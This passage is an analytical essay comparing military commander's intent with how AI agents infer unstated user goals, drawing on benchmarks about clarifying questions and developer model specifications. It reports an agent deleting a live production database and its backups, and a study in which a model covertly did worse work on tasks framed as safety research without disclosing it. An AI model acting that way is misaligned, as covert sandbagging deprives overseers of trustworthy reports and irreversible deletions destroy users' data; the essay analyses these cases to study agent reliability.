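These tests used small or fairly old models with every confirmation step switched off, so their rates don't predict what happens in supervised use. But *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests with a similar pattern. In one, ten language models consistently asked too few questions, and in another, agents invented missing details. Evidence from real use is more encouraging. According to The Decoder's report on a usage study by Anthropic, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That comparison doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments.

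### What asking gains and costs

When instructions leave out important details, AI agents can recover much of the lost performance by asking questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) removed such details from tasks that leading models could already do. On one set of 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on all 100 with full instructions and on 47 with details missing. That rose to 78 when it could question a simulated user who knew the answers.

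Questions also take up the user's time, and some achieve nothing. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of its runs and Sonnet in 73 percent. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. It asked 266 questions when told the user was a supervisor waiting to answer them, but only 124 when told the user was a busy executive. It also gained less from asking the executive, 17 points rather than 26. A commander who tells an agent not to bother him with details may therefore get worse work from it.

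An answer also helps less the later it comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by interrupting agents at fixed points and telling them what their instructions had left out. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never learned the goal had a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance was 78 percent if they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50 percent if they learned it at three-tenths. By seven-tenths, learning it no longer helped.

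Information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway through the task. Agents that received it near the end did worse than agents that never received it, succeeding 25 percent of the time compared with 33 percent. The samples were small, some very small, so the exact percentages matter less than the decline.

In a separate trial, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never. The two models that asked did so for the first time 43 and 50 percent of the way through on average, which is much too late for a question about the goal. This is a good argument for requiring a backbrief before an agent starts, instead of relying on it to ask later.

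### "Your database is gone"

In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a programming education site, lost the site's live database to Claude Code, an AI agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* explains that the agent was helping him move a different website to Amazon's cloud servers. He was managing the servers with Terraform, a tool that can build or destroy an entire setup with one command.

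According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised Grigorev not to run the two sites on the same infrastructure, but he decided that separating them wasn't worth the trouble or the cost. Then a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) identifies as the root cause, led the automation to misidentify what was live and what was safe to delete. A command meant to delete duplicates erased the real system, along with years of course data and the recovery snapshots. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls asking the agent where his database was and being told it was gone. He eventually got it back.

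No engineer would think of adding "but leave the live site standing" to a request to remove duplicates. The agent would almost certainly have agreed, if asked, that the live site should stay up. But it did not know which system was which, so this case is more like Lucan's in the valley at Balaclava than a dispute about what to value. Asking whether the command would touch the live database would have taken seconds.

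Grigorev could have prevented the loss too, by accepting the agent's earlier advice or by checking the command before it ran. Rootly notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Ji and colleagues mention another such loss that year, at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups.

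### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both tell the models to look beyond the literal words of a request. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, without overstepping. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

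The constitution distinguishes what a person is asking for now from the goal behind the request, and both from "background desiderata", the standards the person wouldn't think to mention. For example, a programmer expects help in the programming language he is already using. Background desiderata are close to what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent, although the constitution deals with one person's request and they were writing about a whole force.

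The Model Spec puts more weight than the constitution on settling limits in advance for agents that work with little supervision. The user and the agent should agree which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it has to check back. Stewart would probably recognise this as problem bounding. Under the Model Spec, the agent should also take particular care with actions that nobody can undo. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement during the work, and encourages it to keep going where it can make its choices clear and reversible, and to pause before doing something destructive.

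Both companies therefore depart from the Australian rule, which favours action when a subordinate is in doubt. Pausing before a destructive step is sensible when the user can answer in a few seconds. An army that wanted agents to exploit a brief opening without radio contact would have to train them differently and accept more mistakes like Grigorev's.

Written rules also only state what a developer wants. Ji and colleagues found that the potential for damage barely affected whether agents acted, which is hard to reconcile with either document. But one of the models they tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before the constitution, so their results can't show whether the constitution works.

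### Knowing what the user wants and not doing it

Most of these tests score what an agent did, so they can't distinguish an agent that didn't understand what the user wanted from one that understood but didn't act on it. An agent that leaves the AirPods unbalanced may never have thought about the second listener, or it may be able to explain why shared earphones need centred sound and still have stopped once they were connected.

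When an agent does something the user didn't want, researchers could test whether it lacked background by asking it, in a different session, what the user would want, and comparing its answer with what it did. Bryant and colleagues proposed much the same check for common intent. If the answer is wrong, the agent needs more background. If the answer is right but the action was wrong, more background won't help, and the developer has to change the agent's habits or its aims.

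*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when staff presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented matched tasks as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the tasks presented as safety research. An agent like this could give a flawless backbrief, because a backbrief tests understanding. To detect the underperformance, a commander would have to inspect the work or give the agent the same task under a different description.

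### From phones to battalions

The everyday tests leave out the part of implicit intent that is hardest for a machine to learn, which is what one particular person expects. Two independent experts reviewed every scenario in *Implicit Intelligence*, partly to remove expectations peculiar to the scenario's author. That makes the test fair, but a company commander has to know the battalion commander's peculiar expectations.

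Two other tests come closer to this. *π-Bench* (May 2026) gives each task several hidden intentions, some of which carry over from one session to the next, and records whether the agent inferred them or the user had to supply them. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tested seven agents that could consult a user's past activity and ask the user questions. In some of its tasks a new instruction overrides an old habit, much as a cautious commander might decide for once to take a risk.

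Battlefields also differ from phones in ways that should make agents do worse. In *Implicit Intelligence*, the missing information is always somewhere on the phone, and nobody has planted false information there. The simulated users in Pu and colleagues' study answer immediately and have definite goals, whereas a battalion commander may be out of contact or undecided.

Unlike these requests, orders state a purpose. The person who wants documents deleted doesn't say what the space is for, while B Company's commander knows that the brigade needs a crossing and why it is in a hurry. So agents might do better with a well-written order than with a one-line request. Their tendency to act when asking would be wiser seems more likely to carry over to orders, because it appeared across several models and kinds of task. So does their tendency to ask about missing objects more readily than missing purposes,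 though the evidence comes mainly from one study of software work.

Shattuck's method would test this directly. Researchers could give an agent a battalion order and the two situation reports. The battalion commander could then judge its responses alongside those of real company commanders, without knowing which were which. Half of the agents could also receive the commander's earlier orders and his corrections at past backbriefs, to show how much that background helps. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although it would cost far less than the exercises armies already run.
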